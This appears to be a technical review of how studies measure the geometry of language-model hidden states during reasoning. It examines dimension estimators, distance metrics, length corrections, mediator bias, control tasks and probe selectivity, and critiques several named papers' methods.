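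Here $w$ is the *Theiler window*. Too small a window keeps pairs of states that are close in time, while too large a window leaves few pairs. For example, a window of 10 reduces the 435 pairs among 30 states to 190. *Practical implementation of nonlinear time series methods*, which describes a widely used software package, advises a generous window. For a nearest-neighbour estimator, the equivalent is to search only among tokens more than $w$ positions away, or only among tokens from other solutions.

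Researchers studying language models do not seem to have adopted the remedy. Gjølbye and colleagues search for TwoNN neighbours within a single solution. They sample tokens ten apart, which removes the closest pairs, but they describe no further exclusion. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) apply the correlation dimension to R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and count every pair of distinct tokens. They find that first-layer states resemble random vectors, apart from repeated words, while last-layer states show scaling that they consider consistent with "low-dimensional deterministic chaos".

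Jaca and colleagues' own plots suggest that a window would matter. When they mark which pairs of tokens have similar states, blocks appear along the diagonal, so the states stay in one region for a stretch of text. Pairs within such a stretch could be part of why the estimated dimension is low. The scaling also breaks down when the model samples its tokens at random instead of always choosing the most probable one. They take this as support for chaos, but always choosing the most probable token can also make a small model repeat itself, and they see regular patterns where the output follows a repeated template.

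Adjacent tokens are probably nearest neighbours at some layers but not others. Anderson reports a cosine of −0.4 between successive steps at the final layer, close to the −0.5 expected of unrelated states, so a token's nearest neighbour there may often be an earlier use of the same word. Researchers can settle this by counting how many nearest neighbours are within, say, 20 tokens of each other.

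Excluding a point's neighbours from nearby steps is not always right, even when there are many of them. *Finite-size occupancy scaling of apparent fractal dimensions in stochastic trajectories* (2026) tests random walks in four-dimensional space, whose paths have a true dimension of 2. A random subsample of the points gives an estimate of 2.00, but adding a window that excludes neighbours within 100 steps raises it to 3.09, because those neighbours were part of the path. The window suits questions about the region a path visits, which is usually what claims about a "reasoning manifold" concern. For questions about the path itself, the uncorrected estimate is more suitable, provided there are enough points to measure it.

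### Fifty word problems, thirty tokens each

All of these problems apply to *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, which reports that states "occupy lower-dimensional manifolds" in the middle layers. Its estimate at each layer uses at most 1,500 tokens (50 problems, 30 tokens each) and the Euclidean distances to 20 neighbours.

Thirty tokens cover only the first 17 per cent of a 179-token solution, the length Llama 3.1 8B needed per GSM8K problem in Mehrafarin and Konstas's runs. One step takes roughly 40 tokens, so many samples probably end before the first step is complete. The dimension therefore describes how solutions begin, and a model may begin by restating the question. The 30-token cap applies only to the geometry; the paper's analysis of attention heads allows up to 2,048.

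The source of each state's 20 neighbours also needs checking, because all of them could come from the 29 other states in its own solution. If neighbours came from all solutions in proportion, only 0.4 of the 20 would come from the same solution on average. The paper does not exclude neighbours that are close in time or report how many there are.

A second group of neighbours may come from the prompt. The first state in each solution predicts the first generated token, so it belongs to the last token of the prompt. If the geometry analysis used the same template as the rest of the paper, that token is identical in all 50 problems. In the early layers, these 50 states would form a tight cluster that contains all their neighbours. Common words could form similar clusters.

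The comparison between layers is more reliable than the values themselves. Every layer has the same tokens, number of points and estimator, so none of these can explain the dip. The paper reports a similar pattern in five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The neighbour distances do change in some way in the middle layers. But all five results come from the same design, and the dip could reflect a change in clustering or in the spread of variance instead of a change in dimension. To test this, a researcher could take neighbours only from other problems, leave out the prompt token and extend the sample to complete solutions.

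### What counts as near?

Every estimate so far also depends on a distance. The usual choice is Euclidean distance, but some researchers prefer cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two states. For states of length 1, the two are related by

$$1-\cos(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y})=\tfrac12\lVert\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{y}\rVert^2.$$

For vectors scaled to unit length, Euclidean and cosine distance pick the same nearest neighbours, but the ratio between two cosine distances is the square of the ratio between the corresponding Euclidean distances. TwoNN estimates dimension from $\mu$, the ratio of a point's distances to its second and first nearest neighbours, so switching to cosine distance doubles $\log\mu$ and halves the estimate. The same points that have a TwoNN dimension of 20 by Euclidean distance have a dimension of 10 by cosine distance. The correlation dimension halves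 for the same reason, and Jaca and colleagues note that their values depend on the metric.

A few very large activation dimensions can dominate either measure. Suppose 3,583 coordinates each have a standard deviation of 1 and one more has a standard deviation of 100. That one coordinate accounts for 74 per cent of the average squared distance. If its standard deviation is 200, it accounts for 92 per cent and PCA90 falls to 1, even though the other coordinates vary as before.

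A large coordinate with the same value in every state cancels out of Euclidean distances but distorts cosines. A shared component twice as long as the rest of the state gives unrelated states a cosine of 0.8. Schulte and Rügamer found an average cosine of about 0.8 between states from different prompts in Pythia, compared with about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral. A cosine of 0.7 would therefore be unusually high in Llama but slightly below average in Pythia. Subtracting the average state before computing cosines removes a shared component. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation limits the influence of any single coordinate, but it also amplifies coordinates that the model may hardly use.

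Raw Euclidean distances are also hard to compare between models. If someone doubles a model's embeddings and the output of every layer but leaves its output matrix alone, every hidden state doubles, and so does every distance. The model's predictions stay the same because it rescales each state before using it. The size of a distance is therefore partly an accident of training. Distances also grow with the width of the model. With the same variance per coordinate, distances in Llama 3.1 70B, whose states have 8,192 numbers, would be about 1.4 times those in the 8B model, whose states have 4,096. TwoNN, PCA90 and directness depend on ratios, so they do not change when all distances double, but they can change when some coordinates grow more than others.

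### Distances reweighted by the output matrix

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalars*, argue that raw distances mostly measure noise from outlier dimensions. They weight each direction by its effect on the scores that the model gives to the tokens in its vocabulary. With the output matrix $W$, the length of a movement $\mathbf{v}$ becomes

$$\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert_G=\sqrt{\mathbf{v}^\top W^\top W\mathbf{v}}=\lVert W\mathbf{v}\rVert.$$

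Under this measure, large coordinates that barely affect the scores count for little. But it also makes the geometry depend on the predicted next word, so a change from predicting a digit to predicting a line break may count as a long movement even if the argument has not advanced.

Softmax ignores a constant added to every score, so Jiang and colleagues are not quite right that any change in this distance reflects a real shift in the predicted probabilities. In a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, raising every score by 1 counts as a distance of about 358 and changes no probability. Subtracting the average row from $W$ would remove this error.

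Their method, TRACED, then projects the final-layer states onto eight directions. It chooses the directions in which the steps of correct solutions vary most compared with those of incorrect ones, after scaling the two groups to a similar overall size. No dimension measured in this space could exceed eight, and only solutions that played no part in choosing the directions can fairly test how well they separate the groups. For the projected states $\mathbf{z}_t$, with steps $\mathbf{v}_t$ and changes between steps $\mathbf{a}_t$, the two features are displacement and average curvature:

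$$M=\frac{\lVert\mathbf{z}_T-\mathbf{z}_0\rVert}{T},\qquad \kappa_t=\frac{\sqrt{\lVert\mathbf{v}_t\rVert^2\lVert\mathbf{a}_t\rVert^2-(\mathbf{v}_t\cdot\mathbf{a}_t)^2}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}_t\rVert^3}.$$

Correct solutions tend to have high displacement and low curvature, which Jiang and colleagues interpret as steady progress. Both measures depend on scale, although they describe the curvature as independent of it. When every state doubles in size, displacement doubles and curvature halves, as Menger curvature does. Correct solutions would therefore show the same pattern if their projected states were larger, even if they moved no more steadily than incorrect ones. The method for choosing directions may contribute to this difference in size, because it favours directions in which correct solutions take relatively large steps. Multiplying each solution's curvature by its average step length,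 and dividing its displacement by the same length, would remove the effect of scale.

On mathematics, TRACED predicts correctness about as well as a simple logistic regression probe. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, its AUC is 0.806 on GSM8K and 0.749 on MATH, compared with 0.800 and 0.747 for the probe. Its advantage is larger on GPQA, where its AUC is 0.830 and the probe's is 0.759. TRACED's features therefore carry some information about correctness, but recalculating them in a scale-free form would show how much of it comes from the shape of the path.

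## How does the length of the generated text change the geometry?

Models usually write longer solutions to hard problems, and most geometric statistics change with length even if the hidden states change in the same way throughout. A comparison of easy with hard problems, or of correct with incorrect solutions, can therefore show a difference in shape that comes only from length. Researchers can try to correct for length, but the result may then depend on the correction they choose.

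### Why longer paths are less direct

Suppose that a path has $T$ steps $\mathbf{v}_1,\dots,\mathbf{v}_T$ of equal size $s$ in uncorrelated directions. Its length is $Ts$. The squared distance between its ends is, on average,

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\mathbf{h}_T-\mathbf{h}_0\rVert^2=\sum_t\mathbb{E}\lVert\mathbf{v}_t\rVert^2+2\sum_{t<u}\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{v}_t\cdot\mathbf{v}_u]=Ts^2,$$

because the products of different steps average to zero. The ends are therefore about $s\sqrt{T}$ apart, and

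$$D\approx\frac{s\sqrt{T}}{Ts}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

Directness is about 0.10 after 100 steps and 0.03 after 1,000. A step is the move from one sampled state to the next, so a 1,000-token solution sampled every ten tokens has 100 steps.

Other kinds of movement give other curves. If the states scatter independently around a fixed centre, any two of them are about equally far apart, including the two ends, so $D\approx 1/T$. This gives 0.01 after 100 steps and 0.001 after 1,000. If each step instead combines a random part of size $s$ with a constant drift of size $v$, then

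$$D\approx\sqrt{\frac{v^2+s^2/T}{v^2+s^2}}.$$

With a drift one tenth the size of the random part, directness is 0.14 after 100 steps and levels off near 0.10.

Real hidden states probably mix these patterns. For example, Anderson's average cosine of −0.4 between successive steps fits a random walk with independent scatter added to every state, if the scatter has twice the variance of one step of the walk. Directness would then be $\sqrt{(T+4)/5}\,/\,T$, or 0.046 after 100 steps and 0.014 after 1,000. No single curve describes the effect of length for every model and layer, so researchers have to estimate the effect or design their experiments to avoid it.

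### Raw and corrected correlations

Gjølbye and colleagues estimate it by regression. They compare six reasoning-trained models with instruction-tuned counterparts: four R1-distilled models, QwQ-32B and Phi-4-Reasoning. Two of the six share Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as their baseline, which is why there are 11 models and not 12. Each model attempted 500 problems five times in each of the three domains. For each problem $i$, they average directness over the five runs and fit a line, separately for each model and layer:

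$$\bar D_i=\beta_0+\beta_1\log N_i+\varepsilon_i.$$

Here $N_i$ is the mean number of tokens in the solution segment, and the residual $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of directness that the line does not predict. The length-corrected result is the rank correlation between this residual and problem difficulty. The same correction applies to the other statistics.

The table gives the median correlations with difficulty, with a dash where the paper does not state the median in its text.

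| Problems | Statistic | Reasoning, raw | Reasoning, corrected | Baseline, raw | Baseline, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Directness | −0.73 | +0.41 | – | −0.04 |
| Programming | Curvature variability | – | −0.52 | – | −0.02 |
| Programming | TwoNN | −0.41 | +0.03 | −0.01 | +0.07 |
| Programming | PCA90 | +0.65 | +0.18 | +0.24 | −0.03 |
| Mathematics | Directness | – | +0.05 | – | −0.11 |
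| Satisfiability | Directness | – | +0.26 | – | +0.24 |
| Satisfiability | Curvature variability | – | −0.07 | – | −0.07 |
| Satisfiability | TwoNN | +0.05 | +0.11 | +0.09 | +0.17 |
| Satisfiability | PCA90 | +0.58 | 0.00 | +0.07 | −0.26 |

On programming problems, the correction reverses the result for all six reasoning models. The medians support a narrower claim than the reversal across all three domains that Gjølbye and colleagues describe. On mathematics problems, the baseline models still have a negative correlation after correction. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, goes only from −0.52 to −0.26, while the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-14B goes from −0.54 to about zero. On satisfiability problems, the baseline and reasoning models end up with nearly the same positive correlation, so reasoning training can't explain why it is positive.

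Raw estimates of dimension can be misleading. On the programming solutions, reasoning models' raw TwoNN estimates fall as problems get harder, while their raw PCA90 estimates rise, so the two measures lead to opposite conclusions about whether the models use more dimensions on hard problems. Both correlations shrink greatly after correcting for length. PCA90 rises with length because more states can spread over more directions. TwoNN may fall because a long text is more likely to repeat itself, and a near copy of a state makes its first neighbour very close compared with its second, which lowers the estimate.

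A correction can also create a correlation that was hardly there before. For PCA90 on satisfiability problems, the baselines go from +0.07 to −0.26.

### How a correlation changes sign

For ordinary (Pearson) correlations, the corrected value follows from three raw ones. If $r_{bD}$ is the correlation of difficulty with directness, $r_{bN}$ that of difficulty with log length, and $r_{ND}$ that of log length with directness, then

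$$r_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r_{bD}-r_{bN}\,r_{ND}}{\sqrt{1-r_{ND}^2}}.$$

Rank correlations behave similarly. A raw correlation of −0.73 between difficulty and directness would become +0.40 after the length correction if, hypothetically, log length correlated at +0.90 with difficulty and −0.95 with directness. The calculation is (−0.73 + 0.855) / 0.312 = 0.125 / 0.312 = 0.40.

A positive value therefore means that the model's paths on hard problems are slightly more direct than their length would predict. They are still much less direct than its paths on easy problems, as the raw correlation shows.

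The formula also makes the result fragile, because it divides a small difference between two large numbers by another small number. If length correlates with difficulty at +0.80 instead of +0.90, the corrected value falls from +0.40 to +0.10. Gjølbye and colleagues' own repeats vary noticeably. They ran three series in which they added vectors of different strengths to the hidden states of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B while it solved programming problems. At strength zero nothing is added, so the three series should agree, but their corrected correlations are +0.53, +0.37 and +0.32. All three are positive, but differences of 0.1 or 0.2 between models may be noise.

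### What a wrong curve leaves behind

Regression on log length assumes that directness falls by the same amount each time the length doubles. A random walk doesn't do this. Its directness is 0.1000, 0.0316 and 0.0100 at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps, and the best straight line through these values in log length gives:

| Steps | Directness | Fitted value | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1000 | 0.0922 | +0.008 |
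| 1,000 | 0.0316 | 0.0472 | −0.016 |
| 10,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0022 | +0.008 |

The three paths differ only in length, yet the residuals are high for the shortest and longest paths and low for the middle one. Gjølbye and colleagues check their residuals by computing the rank correlation with length, and they find little correlation for directness. But a U-shaped pattern like this one has a rank correlation of about zero, so the check would miss it.

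With a steeper curve, the line can predict impossible values. If the states scatter around a fixed centre, directness at the same three lengths is 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, and the line predicts about −0.001 for the longest path. Directness cannot be negative, so any solution of that length gets a positive residual. Since the longest solutions mostly belong to the hardest problems, this could raise the corrected correlation.

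The error also depends on how widely lengths vary. For a random walk, the residual in the middle is 2.5 per cent of the true value if the lengths span a factor of three, 11 per cent for a factor of ten and 49 per cent for a factor of a hundred. If reasoning models vary more in length than their baselines, the same correction leaves a larger residual for the reasoning models, which could produce a difference between the groups.

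However, the regression has already removed any linear relation between the residual and log length, so a U-shaped residual adds nothing to an ordinary correlation with difficulty if average difficulty rises linearly with log length. It adds a positive correlation if difficulty rises increasingly fast with log length, and a negative one if difficulty levels off. Plotting difficulty against log length for each model would show which case applies.

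Gjølbye and colleagues tried three alternatives to the log-length correction. One regresses directness on $N^{-1/2}$, which fits a random walk exactly. Another regresses $\log D$ on $\log N$, which fits any power law, including both $1/\sqrt{T}$ and $1/T$. The last compares problems within bins of similar length. They then measured how well each alternative agrees with the original correction, using rank correlations between the results:

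| Correction | Agreement on directness | Agreement on curvature variability | Median curvature result, reasoning models on programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\log N$ | – | – | −0.50 |
| $N^{-1/2}$ | +0.96 | +0.96 | −0.46 |
| $\log D$ on $\log N$ | −0.003 | +0.95 | −0.25 |
| Length bins | −0.62 | +0.50 | −0.02 |

The agreement of +0.96 with the $N^{-1/2}$ correction makes it unlikely that the reversal comes from the curve a random walk would leave after the $\log N$ correction. If directness falls as it does in a random walk, the $N^{-1/2}$ correction removes the effect of length completely, and it gives nearly the same result. But the agreement is only weak evidence about other curves, because the two corrections are nearly the same over a moderate range of lengths. For lengths spread evenly on a log scale between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens, $\log N$ and $N^{-1/2}$ have a correlation of −0.99.

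The other two corrections differ more, and they rank the models differently on directness. Models with a high corrected correlation under one method are no more likely than others to have a high one under the log-log method, and they tend to have a low one under matching. Gjølbye and colleagues report that reasoning models remain above baselines on programming under all four corrections, though the size of the gap varies. They plot each model's values but do not list the medians.

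The low agreement limits how cleanly the reasoning models can separate from the baselines. If every reasoning model scored above every baseline under two corrections, the rankings of the 11 models would still agree at +0.50 even if the order within each group reversed completely. The agreement is −0.62, so either the groups overlap on programming when the researchers match by length, or the figure also covers mathematics and satisfiability, where the groups overlap anyway. The paper does not specify which results the figure covers.

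Curvature variability, which Gjølbye and colleagues consider the more stable measure, keeps a similar ranking of models, but its median effect shrinks from −0.50 to −0.02 when they match by length. They also find that its residuals still fall moderately with length after the log-length correction. Because hard problems have longer solutions, this remaining trend pushes the correlation with difficulty in the same direction as the reported effect.

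Averaging over runs can add another bias, which none of the regressions removes. Suppose one problem takes 10,000 tokens in each of two runs, while another takes 2,000 in one run and 18,000 in the other. Both average 10,000 tokens. If a state is sampled every ten tokens, a random walk has a directness of 0.032 in both runs of the first problem. In the two runs of the second, it has a directness of 0.071 and 0.024, which average 0.047. The second problem therefore has a positive residual even though the model moves in the same way on both. If solution length varies more on hard problems, the corrected correlation will be too high. Fitting the curve to single runs, then averaging the residuals for each problem, would avoid this.

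Shuffling the difficulty labels does not test any of these possibilities, because it also breaks the link between difficulty and length. Gjølbye and colleagues find that the programming results for reasoning models lie in the tails of the distributions that shuffled labels produce. This is evidence against chance, but a leftover effect of length would also put the results in the tails.

The programming results are therefore stronger evidence that the two groups of models differ than they are for any particular value, such as +0.41. The size of the directness effect depends on which of the four corrections is used, and so does whether there is a curvature effect at all.

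### Matching by length and dividing by length

Matching solutions by length avoids having to guess the curve that relates length to a measurement. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) use matching in *U-Space* to test scores that predict whether a reasoning model's answer is wrong. They divide solutions into ten equal groups by token count, calculate the AUC within each group and average the results. Across three models and four benchmarks, matching reduces the AUC of token count alone from 0.686 to 0.524. The remainder above 0.5 probably comes from differences in length within each group, which narrower groups would reduce.

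Matching on length also changes the ranking of other scores. TokUR, which measures how much small random changes to the model's weights alter the token probabilities, does better than the average entropy of the predicted tokens before matching (0.696 against 0.673) but worse afterwards (0.602 against 0.658), so much of its advantage came from length.

Matching solutions by length also narrows the range of difficulty. If log length and difficulty have a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation of difficulty among solutions of equal length is 60 per cent of the overall figure. Correlations within a length-matched group can therefore be smaller even if the underlying relation is the same. This may explain some of the drop in Gjølbye and colleagues' curvature result, though a fall to −0.02 is hard to explain by this alone.

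If two conditions have no lengths in common, their solutions can't be matched by length, but a regression still gives an estimate. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (Singh, Le and colleagues, 2026) compares a prompt that asks for reasoning, one that forbids it and a neutral one that does neither. On yes-or-no questions, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 Thinking model produced a median of 1,012 tokens with the neutral prompt. When the prompt forbade reasoning and the researchers closed the thinking block in advance, it produced 6 tokens almost every time. A regression line through these two groups depends on an assumption about how the measured property changes between 6 and about 100 tokens, and there are almost no solutions in that range to test it.

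A length correction can be tested on tasks where the effect should be absent. Singh and colleagues' score measures whether a model behaves under the neutral prompt as it does when asked to reason, based on features such as token entropy and the consistency of answers to reworded questions. On one-step arithmetic and factual questions, the score was significantly positive in five of eight tests without a length correction, and in one of eight after they regressed each feature on log length. On grade-school word problems, it stayed positive in all four tests after the correction. The correction therefore worked roughly as intended for these features, although none of them describes the shape of a path.

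Some researchers instead divide by the number of tokens. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces*, had a language model mark the sentences in correct math solutions that came after the answer was already well supported. They compared how far the hidden state moves from the end of one sentence to the end of the next:

| Measure | Removable sentences | Other sentences | Ratio |
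|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 21.91 | 44.92 | 0.49 |
| Displacement per token | 1.65 | 2.83 | 0.58 |
| Progress towards the final state | 10.79 | 20.50 | 0.53 |
| Progress per token | 0.84 | 1.28 | 0.66 |

Dividing displacement by length is correct only if displacement grows in proportion to length, as it does on a straight line. In a random walk it grows with the square root of length, and if the points are scattered independently it doesn't grow at all. The choice of correction matters little here because the averages imply similar sentence lengths, roughly 13 and 16 tokens. Dividing by the square root of length gives a ratio of about 0.53, so sentence length explains only a small part of the gap. However, the removable sentences also come later and differ in content.

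The choice matters more for whole solutions, because their lengths vary more. TRACED, the method by Jiang and colleagues, divides the displacement of each solution by its number of steps, $T$. For a random walk, this ratio falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$, so a solution with a quarter of the steps scores twice as high. If correct solutions are shorter, they would score higher and show the "steady progress" that Jiang and colleagues report, even if they moved no more steadily than incorrect ones.

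### When harder thinking causes the longer text

All of these corrections treat length as a nuisance, but it is more plausibly a *mediator*, a step on the causal path from a problem's difficulty to the geometry. Length would be a nuisance if it were a *confounder*, a common cause of difficulty and geometry. But the length of a solution can't cause the problem's difficulty, which is fixed before the model starts writing.

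There are two possible explanations for why hard problems have less direct paths. The first is that the model reasons in the same way about every problem but writes more about hard ones, and longer paths are less direct for the mechanical reasons above. The second is that hard problems lead the model to try several approaches, which lengthens the text and also makes the path double back. Both explanations could produce exactly the same lengths, difficulties and directness values, so a regression on these three quantities would leave the same residuals in either case. The regression removes an artefact if the first explanation is correct, but it removes part of the reasoning that the researcher wanted to study if the second is. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this problem for their own score and conclude that only a direct intervention on length can separate the two cases.

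Correcting for a mediator can also create an effect. Let $b$ be difficulty and $w$ the wordiness of a solution, independent of each other and each with variance 1. Suppose that both make the text longer, so that log length is $L=b+w$. Suppose also that directness falls with length, and that wordy writing adds detours of its own:

$$G=-L-w.$$

Difficulty affects $G$ only by making the text longer. The raw correlation between difficulty and directness is $-1/\sqrt{5}$, or −0.45. Regressing $G$ on $L$ gives a slope of −1.5 and leaves the residual

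$$G+1.5L=\tfrac12(b-w),$$

which has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or +0.71, with difficulty. The sign has reversed, as it did in Gjølbye and colleagues' programming results, although difficulty has no effect on directness at a given level of length and wordiness.

This is because the correction compares solutions of the same length. If a hard problem and an easy one both take 5,000 tokens, the solution to the easy one is probably wordier. The apparent effect of difficulty is then an effect of terse writing. Matching solutions by length has the same problem. The published correlations don't show how much of the programming result comes from terse writing. To find out, a researcher would need a separate measure of wordiness, such as the share of a solution that an editor can delete without losing a step in the argument.

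### Reading equal amounts of text

Another approach is to measure the same number of tokens in every solution, for example the first 1,000, regardless of its total length. Every path then has the same number of steps and needs no length correction. This method also avoids comparing terse solutions to hard problems with wordy solutions to easy ones, except to the extent that excluding solutions that end before token 1,000 causes the same problem.

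A prefix of fixed length covers a larger share of some solutions than of others. The first 1,000 tokens may include all of an easy solution but only the opening of a hard one. Comparing several prefix lengths, such as 250, 500 and 1,000 tokens, would show whether the result depends on the length chosen. Instruction-tuned models often write short solutions, so there may be enough problems with sufficiently long solutions only at the shorter prefix lengths.

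Gjølbye and colleagues cut their solutions by fraction instead, reading the first 10 per cent, 20 per cent and so on. On programming problems, the corrected correlation for each of the six reasoning models changes by less than 0.05 between the first 10 per cent and the whole solution. They conclude that the link between difficulty and geometry appears early. But the first tenth of a 20,000-token solution is still ten times as long as the first tenth of a 2,000-token one. If directness followed a power law in length, cutting every solution to the same fraction $f$ would give

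$$D=c\,(fN)^{-a}=f^{-a}\,cN^{-a}.$$

A leftover effect of length would multiply every value by the same factor, so the residuals would keep their order and the corrected correlation would be the same at every fraction of the solution. Such an effect would therefore also produce a flat curve. The curves are less uniform in mathematics. For Phi-4-Reasoning, the correlation starts negative and becomes positive after about two thirds of the solution.

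Measuring in equal windows throughout the text would cover the whole solution. Biologists use this method for animal tracks, where the same ratio of displacement to distance travelled is called the *straightness index*. *Physical crowding truncates intrinsic Lévy-like motility into caste-specific movement regimes*, a study of termites, calculates the index in 5-second windows and averages over all windows for each insect. A longer recording then gives more windows, but not lower values.

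Gjølbye and colleagues also divide solutions into windows of 100 tokens, but to test whether directness differs between windows with many changes of strategy and windows with few. It differs slightly in five of the seven models they tested. They infer that difficulty is linked to geometry mainly at the scale of the whole solution. That may be right, but length also has its effect at that scale. Averaging the window values for each problem and correlating the averages with difficulty would show whether any of the link remains when every path has ten steps. Because the windows are short, this test could not detect differences in the path over thousands of tokens.

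### Adding length without adding reasoning

Braun and colleagues change the length while keeping the problem fixed by inserting filler. They gave Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, 24 short factual questions, such as the colour of snow, and recorded its answers with an empty thinking block. They then filled the block with a counting sequence ("1, 2, 3, …") and placed the same answer after it, at 100 different lengths up to 20,000 tokens. At each length they checked that this answer was still the model's most probable continuation. The question and answer stay the same, so any trend in a score comes from the inserted text.

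Adding filler to a text affects a score differently depending on how the score combines tokens. Sums, such as the total surprisal of the text, rise with every added token. Averages move towards the filler's average, whatever the original text's average was. A score that Braun and colleagues read from the hidden state at the end of the thinking block changes modestly and then levels off.

They did not measure any paths, but the statistics in this literature combine tokens in the same ways. Path length is a sum, so it will grow with filler. A mean-pooled state is an average, so enough filler will pull it towards the filler's mean state. The distance between the two ends of a path depends only on the states at those ends. Directness divides this distance by path length, so it should fall as the filler gets longer, even though the model has done no more work on the question.

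The same experiment on full solutions could replace the assumed curve with a measured one. A researcher would insert filler of different lengths into a fixed solution, run the model over the text and record how directness changes. The result would depend on the filler. Counting is unusually regular, so if the hidden states drift steadily as the numbers rise, directness will fall less than it would with ordinary text. The experiment would therefore need several kinds of filler, including passages from the model's solutions to unrelated problems. He and colleagues' editor could provide the opposite test, since it shortens a solution without deleting the steps that support its answer. If directness changed as much under these edits as it does between short and long natural solutions, the mechanical account would be enough to explain the difference. If it changed much less, length alone could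 not explain the difference, and a correction based on natural solutions would also remove something other than the effect of length.

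## What should reasoning be compared with?

Suppose a model's hidden states have an intrinsic dimension of about 10 while it solves math problems, even after a correction for length. This may still have nothing to do with reasoning. If the dimension is also about 10 while the model recites a poem, low dimension is a property of its text in general. To attribute the structure to reasoning, a researcher needs a *control*, a condition that is as similar as possible to the reasoning condition but involves no reasoning.

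### A low dimension with nothing beside it

*Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* illustrates the problem. The researchers gave open-weight models questions from MMLU's "Other" category and estimated the dimension of the path each response traced. In many cases the dimension settled below ten, and they conclude that "reasoning is realized as a low-dimensional dynamical process".

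The "Other" category covers 13 subjects, including nutrition, marketing and virology, and many of its questions only require a model to recall a fact. The study does not separate these from questions that need reasoning. Its figures compare the responses only with the embeddings of the model's whole vocabulary, whose dimension is close to the width of the hidden state. The vocabulary is a set of more than 100,000 vectors without context, whereas a response is a sequence of related states, so any coherent text would probably have a lower dimension than the vocabulary, whether or not it contained reasoning.

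The methods section lists three controls: shuffling the order of tokens within each path, replacing the questions with "non-cognitive or weakly structured prompts", and cutting the responses short. The researchers give no numbers for these controls, saying only that they "did not reproduce the stable, compact manifolds". They apparently measured a non-reasoning condition, but readers can't compare it with the main result without those numbers.

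For the other two controls, the statement is puzzling. The dimension estimate depends only on distances between states. The paper's second statistic, the *information volume*, depends only on a sum over states:

$$V=\tfrac12\log\det\left(I+\frac{d}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\tilde{\mathbf{h}}_t\tilde{\mathbf{h}}_t^{\top}\right),$$

where $d$ is the width, $T$ the number of states and $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}_t$ a state minus the average of its path. Neither depends on order, so shuffling the recorded states must give exactly the original values. Cutting the responses short was supposed to show that long responses do not cause the low dimension. If the structure really disappeared in shorter responses, length would be part of the explanation.

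The researchers also combine $V$, the path dimension and the vocabulary dimension into a score, which has a rank correlation above 0.9 with benchmark results across models. This comparison also needs a control, because wider models have a higher vocabulary dimension, tend to have a higher $V$ (since $d$ appears in the formula), and usually do better on benchmarks. The models range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, so parameter count alone might correlate just as strongly with benchmark results.

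### What each control can support

| Control | Holds fixed | Leaves free | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer to the same question | Question, model | Length, wording, unwritten reasoning | Writing out steps changes the geometry |
| Factual recall | Model | Subject, difficulty, length of prompt and answer | These two sets of questions differ |
| Copying a solution from the prompt | Model, generated text, length | Prompt, certainty about the next token | The structure depends on producing the solution, beyond its text |
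| Summary of equal length | Model, length | Wording, subject | Not all coherent text of this length has the structure |
| Filler tokens after the question | Question, model, number of tokens | Wording, unwritten reasoning | The structure needs written steps, beyond extra positions |
| Shuffled text | Words, length | Grammar, meaning, predictability | The structure depends on coherent language |
| Same problem in a base or instruction-tuned model | Problem, often the architecture | Wording, length, accuracy | Training changed the states, the text or both |
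| Untrained network | Architecture, input | Everything learned | The structure depends on training |
| Shuffled labels | Every hidden state | All links between states and labels | The states predict the label better than chance |

Untrained networks and shuffled text are the easiest controls to pass. An untrained network has no grammar, facts or vocabulary, so it will lack almost any property of a trained model. Shuffling removes nearly as much, and it removed the peak in dimension that Cheng and colleagues found in ordinary prose.

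Copying is the control task that keeps the most variables fixed. The researcher puts a finished solution in the prompt and asks the model to repeat it, so the generated tokens are the same as in the original solution. A difference in geometry then cannot be due to wording or length. However, the model might still rework the problem as it copies. It will also be more certain about each next token than when it reasons, which matters most at the final layer.

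Gjølbye and colleagues use matched pairs to compare two models on the same problem, but each model writes its own solution, so the texts can differ. Running both models over one fixed text would remove that difference. The comparison would then show how the models process a given solution, since at least one of them would not have written it.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Probes need their own control, because a probe can learn to predict the labels without using the property under study. Suppose a probe reads the model's state at each word of a math solution and predicts whether the current step is an addition or a multiplication. "Altogether" appears mostly in additions and "each" mostly in multiplications, so the probe could succeed just by memorising which words go with which operation.

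Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) divides the procedure into two steps. The first assigns a random label to each word in the vocabulary, so "altogether" might be labelled "multiplication" and "each" might be labelled "addition". The second gives every occurrence of a word its assigned label, in both the training and the test data. A probe can predict these labels only by identifying each word and memorising its label. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this *control task*.

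Here are invented results for two probes:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 90% | 62% | 28 points |
| Large neural network | 93% | 88% | 5 points |

The network is more accurate, but it could have reached 93 per cent largely by memorising words, so the linear probe's 90 per cent is better evidence that the states represent the operation.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang found the same kind of conflict between layers of ELMo, an early language model. Part-of-speech probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer but substantially more selective on the second. A researcher who chooses layers by accuracy alone may therefore choose the layer where words are easiest to recognise. Hewitt and Liang also found that linear part-of-speech probes were more selective than small neural networks, at similar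 accuracy.

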